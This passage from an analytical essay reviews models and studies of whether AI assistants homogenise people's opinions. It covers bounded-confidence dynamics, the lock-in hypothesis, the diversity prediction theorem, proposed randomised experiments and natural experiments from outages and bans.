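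The same algebra works for opinions. Suppose three people start at 2, 5 and 8 and settle halfway between their first opinion and the assistant's position. With a constant source at 9, they end at 5.5, 7 and 8.5. If developers keep retraining the assistant on the three people's average opinion, it settles at 5 and they end at 3.5, 5 and 6.5. The differences between people halve in both cases, so when people remain attached to their first opinions, retraining by itself gives no reason to expect a narrower spread than a constant source would produce.

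Acemoglu and colleagues let people average opinions however far apart they are, and Bos and Bosi explicitly rule out clusters that never communicate. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, which has a confidence bound ε, however, people often end up in separate clusters, which lie more than ε apart, as *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) notes. There may then be no common opinion to judge for accuracy, and society's average error could hide that one cluster is right and another badly wrong.

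A bound also affects who influences the assistant and whom it influences. Suppose 60 people hold the opinion 0.2, 40 hold 0.8, and ε = 0.25. An assistant that learns equally from all of them starts at their average, 0.44, so only the lower camp listens to it. If the assistant stayed at 0.44, the lower camp would join it there and the upper camp would remain at 0.8. But if developers update it to the current average after every round, and listeners have a pull of 0.2, the assistant moves up as the lower camp does. After five rounds it is at 0.56, close enough for the upper camp to listen, and everyone eventually agrees at about that point.

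Retraining united two camps that a constant source would have left apart. It also gave the 40 people in the upper camp more influence than their numbers justify, since without the bound everyone would have agreed at 0.44. They gained this influence over the assistant's other users by ignoring the assistant. If the camps had been equal in size, the assistant would have started at 0.5, out of range of both, and no one's opinion would have changed.

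This assumes the assistant learns from everyone. If it learned only from the lower camp, its position would be 0.2 and nobody would move. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what might happen if each competing assistant learns from its own users. It draws on an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude.

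Törnberg and colleagues then trained two copies of each of three open models on simulated feedback based on survey data. One copy got 90% of its feedback from Democrats, and the other got 90% from Republicans. They tested the copies on 160 new questions that divide the parties. The two copies chose different answers 12% of the time for Mistral, 21% for GPT-OSS and 41% for Qwen. In every run, the differences on average followed the politics of the feedback. In a single series of runs with a smaller Qwen model, replacing the separate feedback with feedback from the whole population reduced the disagreement from 32% to 4%.

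The 90% split was deliberately extreme, and gentler training produced disagreement of only 3% to 4%. Some of the disagreement may come from randomness in training. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four assistants, small initial differences grew only when users cared enough about political fit and the assistants responded strongly enough to feedback. Törnberg and colleagues have not shown that real users would notice the differences that training created and switch assistants because of them. Still, their results suggest that assistants that learn from their users could narrow opinion within each audience and widen the gap between audiences.

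### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the feedback loop between people and language models can make a population confident of something false. In their mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity, and each user takes a new measurement in every round. They combine evidence by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to estimates that seem more certain.

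Users treat the assistant's estimate as independent evidence, although it comes partly from their own earlier reports. Someone who reports an estimate of 10 may hear 10 back, take this as confirmation, and report 10 again with more confidence. Let λ₁ be the assistant's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the assistant, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own evidence. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, this recycled confidence grows faster than the new evidence, and the group settles on a wrong value. With 100 users, this happens if both kinds of trust are above about 0.1.

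Whether a billion users would easily meet the condition for lock-in depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If the assistant divides a fixed amount of trust equally among its users, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), lock-in requires λ₂ to be greater than 1, which means people would have to trust the assistant more than their own evidence. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. The final value is a weighted average of everyone's measurements, with the early ones counting most. A large group with unbiased measurements could therefore lock in a value very close to the truth, but a shared early error would be much more harmful.

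Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held a view on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, an authority read and summarised everyone's views, and each person consulted it before updating their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the mean moved from 0.5 to 0.9. Averaging alone would not cause this, so the shift must come from how the language model summarises and revises views. Real people may not respond the same way, especially since the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority.

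The third part of the study uses WildChat, the archive of real ChatGPT conversations. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from about a year of conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad groups at the top and specific concepts at the ends. The distance between two concepts grows with the size of the smallest group that contains both. They used these distances to measure the variety of concepts in users' messages. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

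Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The site switched to a newer version of one of these models on three dates with enough data to analyze, and the trend turned downward each time. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for date, language and other factors. All six measures pointed to less variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main result was not among them (p = 0.07).

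### What the logs can tell us about beliefs

The WildChat analysis measures which topics people write about, regardless of which side they take. If an approaching election led more people to ask about abortion, the variety of concepts could fall while opinions on abortion stayed just as divided.

The users and their reasons for using the site may also have changed. WildChat's data come from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT, and some visitors used it to run their own software. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations with repeated openings, most of which probably came from such software, but less obvious cases may remain. The GPT-4 data also have an unexplained four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have divided their tasks between the two models, which could partly explain the opposite trends.

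They chose their method with such problems in mind. A gradual change in the audience should not cause a sudden change in the trend on the day of a version change. But something else could have changed at about the same time, and three dates are too few to rule that out. Following the same users helps with changes in the audience, but those users may still bring different tasks to a more capable model.

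Even if the new versions did change what people write, that would not establish a feedback loop. A new version gives different answers from the day it is released, and those answers could change people's writing even if the model had learned nothing from users. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as early-stage evidence, which seems fair.

### When individuals improve and the group gets worse

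A narrower spread of opinion can make a group more accurate or less accurate. For estimates of a quantity with a true value θ, the relation is exact:

(x̄ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the group's average estimate. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the second is their diversity, which is the variance of their estimates. Scott Page of the University of Michigan summarises this as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity" and calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general account for groups of machine-learning models.

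Suppose the truth is 50 and five people guess 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80. They then consult an assistant, and each moves halfway to its answer.

| | Average guess | Collective squared error | Average individual squared error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 52 | 4 | 300 | 296 |
| Assistant says 60 | 56 | 36 | 110 | 74 |
| Assistant says 50 | 51 | 1 | 75 | 74 |

When the assistant's answer is 60, the average individual becomes much more accurate, but the group's average becomes less accurate. The high and low guesses had largely cancelled each other out, and now the assistant pulls them all toward the same wrong answer. When the assistant gives the right answer, individuals and the group both improve. The standard deviation halves in both cases, so we cannot tell from the spread alone whether the assistant has helped.

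Smaller individual errors are only weak evidence that the group's average has become more accurate. In this example, any answer from the assistant between about 18 and 78 would reduce the average individual error, but only an answer between 44 and 52 would reduce the error of the group's average. The assistant can help even when it is further from the truth than the group's average, provided it is wrong in the other direction. For example, an answer of 46 would move the average from 52 to 49.

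A shared error matters more in a larger group. Suppose 1,000 people make independent errors with a variance of 300 and no common bias. Their errors almost cancel in the average, which has an expected squared error of only 0.3. If they all move halfway to an assistant whose own error has a variance of 100, the expected squared error of each individual falls from 300 to 100, but the expected squared error of their average rises to about 25.

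Real people rarely make independent errors, because they read the same news and talk to each other. If everyone's estimate is about 20 too high, the squared error of the average is about 400 however many people there are. Moving everyone's estimate halfway to that of an accurate assistant reduces it to about 100. An assistant is therefore most likely to help a group that shares a bias, provided the assistant doesn't share it.

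Disagreeing more does not by itself make a group more accurate. If people's opinions spread out further around the same average, diversity rises, but the average individual error rises by the same amount, so the group's average is no better.

Whether individual or collective error matters more depends on how people use their opinions. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine acts on their own estimate, so individual error matters most. For a committee that averages its members' forecasts, collective error matters most. If the committee uses the middle guess instead, the assistant that says 60 still does harm, because it moves the middle guess from 50, the correct answer, to 55.

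### Well-founded agreement and useful dissent

The best argument for convergence is that much disagreement about facts is error. If an assistant persuades people that a safe vaccine is safe, opinions become more alike and people make better decisions. Nobody benefits from keeping mistaken beliefs about the vaccine for the sake of variety. Thejaswi and colleagues acknowledge that shared conventions can also help in writing, by making texts clearer and easier to evaluate.

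People can also benefit from advice without all hearing the same answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions before and after they saw advice from several AIs. With three AIs, accuracy improved in most cases, whether the AIs agreed or not. With five, accuracy did not improve significantly when the AIs were almost evenly split. So some disagreement among sources may do individuals little harm, although too much may leave them unsure what to do.

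Those who want to preserve dissent often have in mind questions that are still being investigated. Liapis and Panagopoulos bring together several arguments from the philosophy of science. Philip Kitcher argued that a research community does better when its members pursue different approaches. Helen Longino emphasised the value of perspectives from which people can criticise one another. Kevin Zollman showed how temporary diversity of opinion can prevent a community from agreeing too early. For example, if the first few trials of a good treatment happen to go badly and every doctor abandons it, nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

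These arguments are compatible with the case for convergence. A population that agrees with the best current evidence will usually be more accurate today, but one that keeps some dissenters is more likely to discover later that the current answer is wrong. Dissenters who test an unpopular theory may produce new evidence, whereas people who disagree because they misread a headline only add to the spread of opinions. Researchers can also test a theory they think is probably false, so a community can investigate alternatives even when most of its members agree.

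Individual users have little reason to consider these collective effects. In the five-person example, people are on average much better off following the assistant whose answer is 60, and none of them can see that the group's average has got worse. Thejaswi and colleagues find a similar problem in their model of writing. Each writer gains clarity by conforming but ignores the value of a distinctive style to others, so writers may conform more than is good for them as a group.

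Many public questions have no true value to put in the equation. Whether a city should cap rents depends partly on the factual question of what would happen to the supply of housing, and partly on how much weight tenants' and owners' interests deserve. Better information could reasonably bring people together on the factual question. Agreement on how to weigh the interests is not a sign of accuracy, and an assistant that draws everyone toward one position favours some people's priorities over others'. Learning from everyone equally would not remove this problem because, as Törnberg and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide whose preferences count in the common pool and when a minority's claims deserve protection from the majority.

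## Studies that could separate the explanations

None of the experiments described so far compared one shared assistant with several different ones over months of ordinary use and measured the spread of people's opinions. An experiment that did so could show whether the spread falls and, if so, whether the assistant's fixed position is the cause.

### An experiment with four groups

Researchers would ask people for their opinions on about ten issues, chosen in advance, and randomly assign each person to one of four groups. The first group would have no assistant. The second would share an assistant that takes the same position with everyone. In the third, each person would get one of two assistants with different positions, assigned at random. The fourth would have an assistant that tailors its answers to each user's view. People with an assistant would use it for whatever they like for several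 months, and then everyone would give their opinions again.

Because people choose their own questions, the result reflects how rarely an issue comes up. Choosing the issues in advance matters because opinions on a few out of a hundred issues would narrow by chance.

The table shows the predicted final standard deviation of opinions, starting from 1, if each user closes a fifth of the gap between their opinion and the answers they get (a = 0.2). The predictions assume that opinions follow a bell curve. The shared assistant's answers match the average opinion, as do the tailored assistant's before it adjusts them (s = 0.8). The two different assistants give answers one unit above and one unit below the average.

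| Group | People listen at any distance | People listen only within 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One shared assistant | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Two assistants, two units apart | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Tailored assistant | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The figure of 0.82 may look surprisingly low. A user of one of the two assistants ends at 0.8x + 0.2m, where m is 1 for half the users and −1 for the others. Chance decided who got which assistant, so m is unrelated to x and the variances of the two terms add up:

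0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 1 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

The standard deviation of users' opinions is the square root of 0.68, or about 0.82. The disagreement between the assistants adds only 0.04 to the variance, while the pull toward fixed positions removes 0.36. To leave the spread unchanged, the assistants would have to be six units apart, one three standard deviations above the average user and the other three below. Several assistants with fixed positions can therefore narrow opinion almost as much as one.

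This depends on who uses which assistant. If everyone above the average used the higher assistant and everyone below it used the lower one, the standard deviation would be 0.97. Törnberg and colleagues found that people sort themselves to some extent between Grok and Claude, so a group whose members choose between the two assistants would be worth adding.

A confidence bound changes the predictions a great deal. If people ignore answers more than 1 unit from their own opinion, about two thirds of them still listen to the shared assistant, but the remaining third account for about 80% of the variance. With two assistants, the spread hardly changes. The higher assistant reaches people whose opinions are between 0 and 2, and moves some of them outward and others inward.

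With this bound, the shared and tailored assistants lead to the same standard deviation, so a study could distinguish them by the distance curve but not by spread alone. Someone 2 units from the shared assistant would not move, whereas someone 2 units from the tailored assistant's own position would move by 0.08, because the answer they saw was only 0.4 away.

Researchers would also need to have some people in each group talk to one another, since a common source can bring separate camps close enough to influence each other, and conversation can then draw them together. These discussions should include only people with the same kind of assistant, so that one group doesn't influence another. Taking the assistant away from some people halfway through would show whether they drift back to their old opinions, and whether those who talk to each other stay closer together than those who don't.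 Besides the standard deviation of opinions, researchers should record clusters and party averages to detect separate camps.

These studies would also have to check what the assistants actually told people. GPT-4o gave up much of its assigned position when Jiang and colleagues had it argue with participants, so the value of m or s in real conversations may differ from the planned one.

Long experiments with chatbots are feasible. Velez and colleagues kept 2,566 of their 3,160 participants to the end, and people's average trust in the custom-built assistant rose slightly during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a four-week randomised experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). *Tailored to you* (2026) comes closest to comparing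 shared and tailored assistants. For five days, 992 people sought advice from a model that remembered their earlier conversations, one that used their answers to a survey, or one with no personalisation. The experiment measured how people felt about the AI and how they sought advice and shared information, but did not test whether political opinions converge.

### Why the experiment must be large

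A standard deviation is hard to measure precisely. If opinions follow a bell curve, an estimate from n people has a standard error of about 1/√(2n) on a logarithmic scale. For the difference between two groups of n people each, the standard error is 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so each group needs

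n ≈ (2.8 / ln(ratio of the standard deviations))²

Detecting a 10% fall requires about 700 people per group. Detecting a 3.4% fall, which is close to the ceiling estimated earlier for immigration over eight weeks, requires about 6,500. If months of ordinary use close only 2% of the gap for everyone, each group needs about 19,000.

By this formula, Velez and colleagues' comparison of their stealth group with everyone else could have detected a fall of about 7.5% in the standard deviation. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 people. Even with 900 people in just two groups, it could detect only a fall of about 12% or more. But the experiment is meant to measure which way political attitudes move, which is easier.

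Researchers would need about 8,500 people in each group to distinguish the standard deviation of 0.82 in the group with two assistants from the 0.80 in the group with a shared assistant. But the users of the two assistants should end up 0.4 apart on average, and about 63 users of each would be enough to detect that. A fairly small study could therefore show that an assistant's position influences people, but not whether the assistant narrows the range of their opinions.

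Earlier answers from the same people make the task easier. Someone who starts far from the average will probably end far from it, so researchers can subtract much of the chance variation between groups. If c is the correlation between people's first and last answers, adjusting for the first answers multiplies the required number by about 1 − c⁴. The 6,500 falls to about 3,800 if c = 0.8 and to about 2,200 if c = 0.9. Asking about several issues also helps if people's answers on them are not too closely related.

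Dropout could bias the experiment however many people take part. If the tenth of a group with the most extreme opinions leaves, the standard deviation of those who remain is 21% lower, although nobody has changed their mind. That drop is about the same as the effect of a shared assistant with a pull of 0.2. People with strong views might be the first to give up on an assistant that keeps disagreeing with them. Researchers should compare the starting opinions of those who leave each group, and pay people to answer the final survey even if they have stopped using the assistant.

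Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list dropout among the main weaknesses of long experiments with chatbots. They also note that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and that most experiments last only weeks.

It is also hard to keep a group from using an assistant when its members can open ChatGPT on their phones. If 30% of them used the shared assistant anyway, the ratio of the groups' standard deviations would be 0.85 instead of 0.80. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, which would let outside researchers randomise what people see in the assistant they already use. They also note that AI companies are well placed to run randomised experiments on their own users.

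### When the assistant changes

Until someone runs such an experiment, events that change people's access to an assistant may give some of the same information. The most frequent are model replacements, when millions of users get a new version at about the same time. Users' own views and interests would not otherwise change suddenly that day, so a sudden shift in opinion would suggest that the assistant caused it.

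However, replacing the assistant with a new version would often be a poor test of homogenisation. If the new version takes a different position but has the same pull and tailoring, the averaging model predicts a shift in the mean and no further change in spread, because the position of a constant source does not affect how much it narrows opinion. A replacement that reduced tailoring would be more useful. With a pull of 0.2, reducing tailoring from s = 0.8 to s = 0.5 would increase the fall in the standard deviation from 4% to 10%. Researchers can therefore interpret a replacement only if they have put the same questions, from users with different views, to both versions.

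Publicity about a model replacement can also affect the results. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users formed a protest movement, Keep4o, which *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies. Users angry about losing a model may use the new one less or switch to another service. The paper also quotes a notice that the system may switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation. A particular user's answers may therefore not have changed on the official replacement date.

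The WildChat analysis by Qiu and colleagues partly avoids the problem of publicity, because the site usually switched versions later than OpenAI released them and so the switches did not coincide with launch-day news. But the analysis measured the variety of topics in people's messages. A similar study of opinions would need frequent surveys before and after each switch.

Companies sometimes introduce a tool in one country before another, which gives researchers a comparison group. In 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared how petitions changed in each country. They estimate that the tool produced more than half of the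 petitions written by people who had access to it.

Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions from the same country and week by 0.056 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average before the tool was 0.240. Petitions became about 50% longer but did not attract more comments or signatures. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the most frequent.

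This is strong evidence that the tool made the texts more alike, because the countries had followed similar trends before the roll-out and people who wrote petitions both before and after it showed the same pattern. But similar wording does not show that the writers held similar opinions. If researchers had surveyed users in all four countries during those eleven weeks, they could have used the roll-out to test whether opinions converged too.

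### When the assistant disappears

Outages appeal to researchers because they cut off access to an assistant regardless of users' opinions. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used the number of seconds a ChatGPT outage overlapped with a student's work on a question to estimate how ChatGPT affects grades. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared outages with activity on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, while programs already running kept trading.

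Losing access to an AI assistant can affect grades on an exercise or the writing of new programs within hours, but it probably does not change opinions on immigration that quickly. Wu's registry contains 709 disruptions of between one hour and a day at 17 AI developers from January 2025 to October 2026. They lasted about 3.6 hours on average, or half a percent of a month. If an assistant has been shaping someone's views for a year, losing it for an afternoon should make no measurable difference. Habits formed with an assistant may also persist when it is unavailable. Wu cites research on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down.

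Outages could be more useful for studying writing. If posts on a forum become more varied whenever assistants fail, people may have been relying on assistants for wording as they wrote. The change could also have other causes, because a failure at a shared cloud provider might take down other websites too, and the people who still post during an outage may differ from those who wait.

A national ban lasts longer. Italy's data-protection agency banned ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023, and several groups of researchers have used the ban as a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that software releases by Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub who belonged to an organisation fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study how ChatGPT affects programmers'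 coding, skills and knowledge sharing. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes a study of how the ban affected the stock-market value of Italian firms.

These studies did not measure the spread of opinion. Unlike an experiment on individuals, a ban also removes the assistant from people's friends and colleagues, so a comparison between countries would include effects that pass from person to person. But people can get round a ban or switch to another assistant, and the quick recovery on GitHub suggests that programmers adapted somehow. Any political event in Italy that month could also have changed opinions there. A survey of 10,000 Italians would not solve this, because it would still cover only one country under one ban.

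### Following people and reading their conversations

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, could follow opinions for years instead of months. If participants also shared their chat records, researchers could see what each person asked and how the assistant answered. They could then estimate reach, tailoring and the distance curve under ordinary conditions. Mitchell and colleagues describe growing efforts to let users donate anonymised conversations for research.

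Usage records matter because survey answers about AI use are vague. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics at least "rarely". Such an answer could mean one question about a ballot measure or a weekly conversation about immigration.

Even with complete panel records, researchers can't easily separate the effects of an assistant from the reasons people use it. People who take up AI may be younger or more open to new ideas, and their opinions might have converged anyway. A change of opinion can also lead to use, as when someone asks an assistant about a policy because they have started to doubt it. Unless researchers compare users with non-users who started from the same opinions, regression to the mean will look like a pull toward the centre. Measuring people before they start using an assistant reduces all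 these problems but does not remove them.

Conversation logs without surveys are better for describing what assistants do than for measuring their effects. Researchers can use them to see how often an issue comes up and whether people with different views get different answers. But the logs don't usually include a person's opinions before and after using the assistant. Those opinions are hard to infer from requests, since someone who asks for the best case against abortion may want it for a school debate. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies hold most of the long-term records privately.

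### Why simulated people are no substitute

Running the four-group experiment on language models would be far cheaper. Researchers can assign each copy of a model a background and an opinion, let thousands of these agents talk to one another, and add an assistant. Such simulations have some empirical support. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites one system, OpinioNet, that reproduced changes of opinion on real social media better than the Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded-confidence models.

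But simulated people have a tendency of their own that could be mistaken for the effect of an assistant. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had agents exchange posts on contested topics and tested which mathematical rule best described how their opinions changed. One version of the rule was

xᵢ(t + 1) = p × (weighted average of current opinions) + q × xᵢ(0) + (1 − p − q) × b

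The first two terms come from Friedkin and Johnsen's model. The last term pulls every agent toward a position b, which depends on the language model and the topic but not on the opinion the agent was told to hold. Including this term reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%.

The term has the same form as a constant source at position b, so a simulated population behaves as if it already had a shared assistant before the researchers add one. If the added assistant runs on the same language model as the simulated population, it may well pull opinions in the same direction.

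Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how much the opinions of language-model agents converge without any contact. They gave 25 agents different roles and opinions and had them write about four contested topics for ten rounds. Among agents that saw only their own earlier text, the variance in opinions still fell by 44% on average. This is a fall of about a quarter in the standard deviation, more than the 20% predicted for real people with a shared assistant. Agents that read each other's text converged further in 98 of 108 comparisons, often toward one side of the issue. Without the runs in which agents saw only their own text, all of the convergence would have looked like social influence. Fadel and colleagues state that their findings "concern prompted language models, not people".

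Agents' opinions can also move outside the range in which they all started, which averaging does not allow. *Hidden Anchors* found that this can happen if the model tends toward a position outside that range.

The result also depends on which model simulates the people. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, ran the same debate on the same networks with two models and got substantially different patterns of opinion change. In their simulation, an agent that accepted an argument moved one step toward the other agent's opinion however far away it was, so the researchers' rule produced part of the distance curve. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) likewise questions the common assumption that researchers can swap one language model for another because the prompt controls how an agent behaves.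 A real population involves no such choice, so there is no obvious way to decide which model gives the right answer.

Simulated populations also start with too little variety, which is a serious flaw when variation is the outcome being measured. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites evidence that they don't reproduce the full variation of human samples. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which simulated groups of people using AI, presents its results only as hypotheses to test on human participants.

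The same caution applies when a simulation agrees with the averaging model. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports no reliable advantage for distributed sources when agents see the same amount of material. This resembles the prediction that two assistants narrow opinion almost as much as one, but the convergence is in the agents' wording rather than their opinions. Simulations are more useful for rehearsing an experiment, for example to check whether the planned analysis recovers a confidence bound that the researchers built into the simulation.

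### Results that would count against homogenisation

The clearest evidence against homogenisation would be that opinions in the shared-assistant group end up as widely spread as in the group without an assistant, even though the shared-assistant group's members had often discussed the issues. If each group had 6,500 people and the standard deviations were equal, the 95% margin of error would rule out a fall in standard deviation of more than about 2.4%. A smaller study that failed to find a significant fall would be much weaker evidence.

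Records of what people asked the assistant would help explain a null result. If hardly anyone raised the issues, the assistant does not narrow opinion as people use it now, but it might if they consulted it about politics more often. If people did raise the issues and got consistent answers, the assistant has little lasting effect on their opinions. If people shifted on average by the same amount in the same direction, whatever their starting opinion, that would show that the assistant influences them without making them more alike.

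Other results would count against particular explanations. If opinions narrowed but the users of the two different assistants did not move apart on average, the assistants' positions could not explain the narrowing. People might instead have learned the same facts from both. If the tailored assistant narrowed opinion as much as the shared one, and people in both groups moved in proportion to their distance, a fixed position could not explain the narrowing. If the spread of opinions returned to its old level after researchers removed the assistant, even among people who talked to each other, the narrowing would last only as long as people kept using it.
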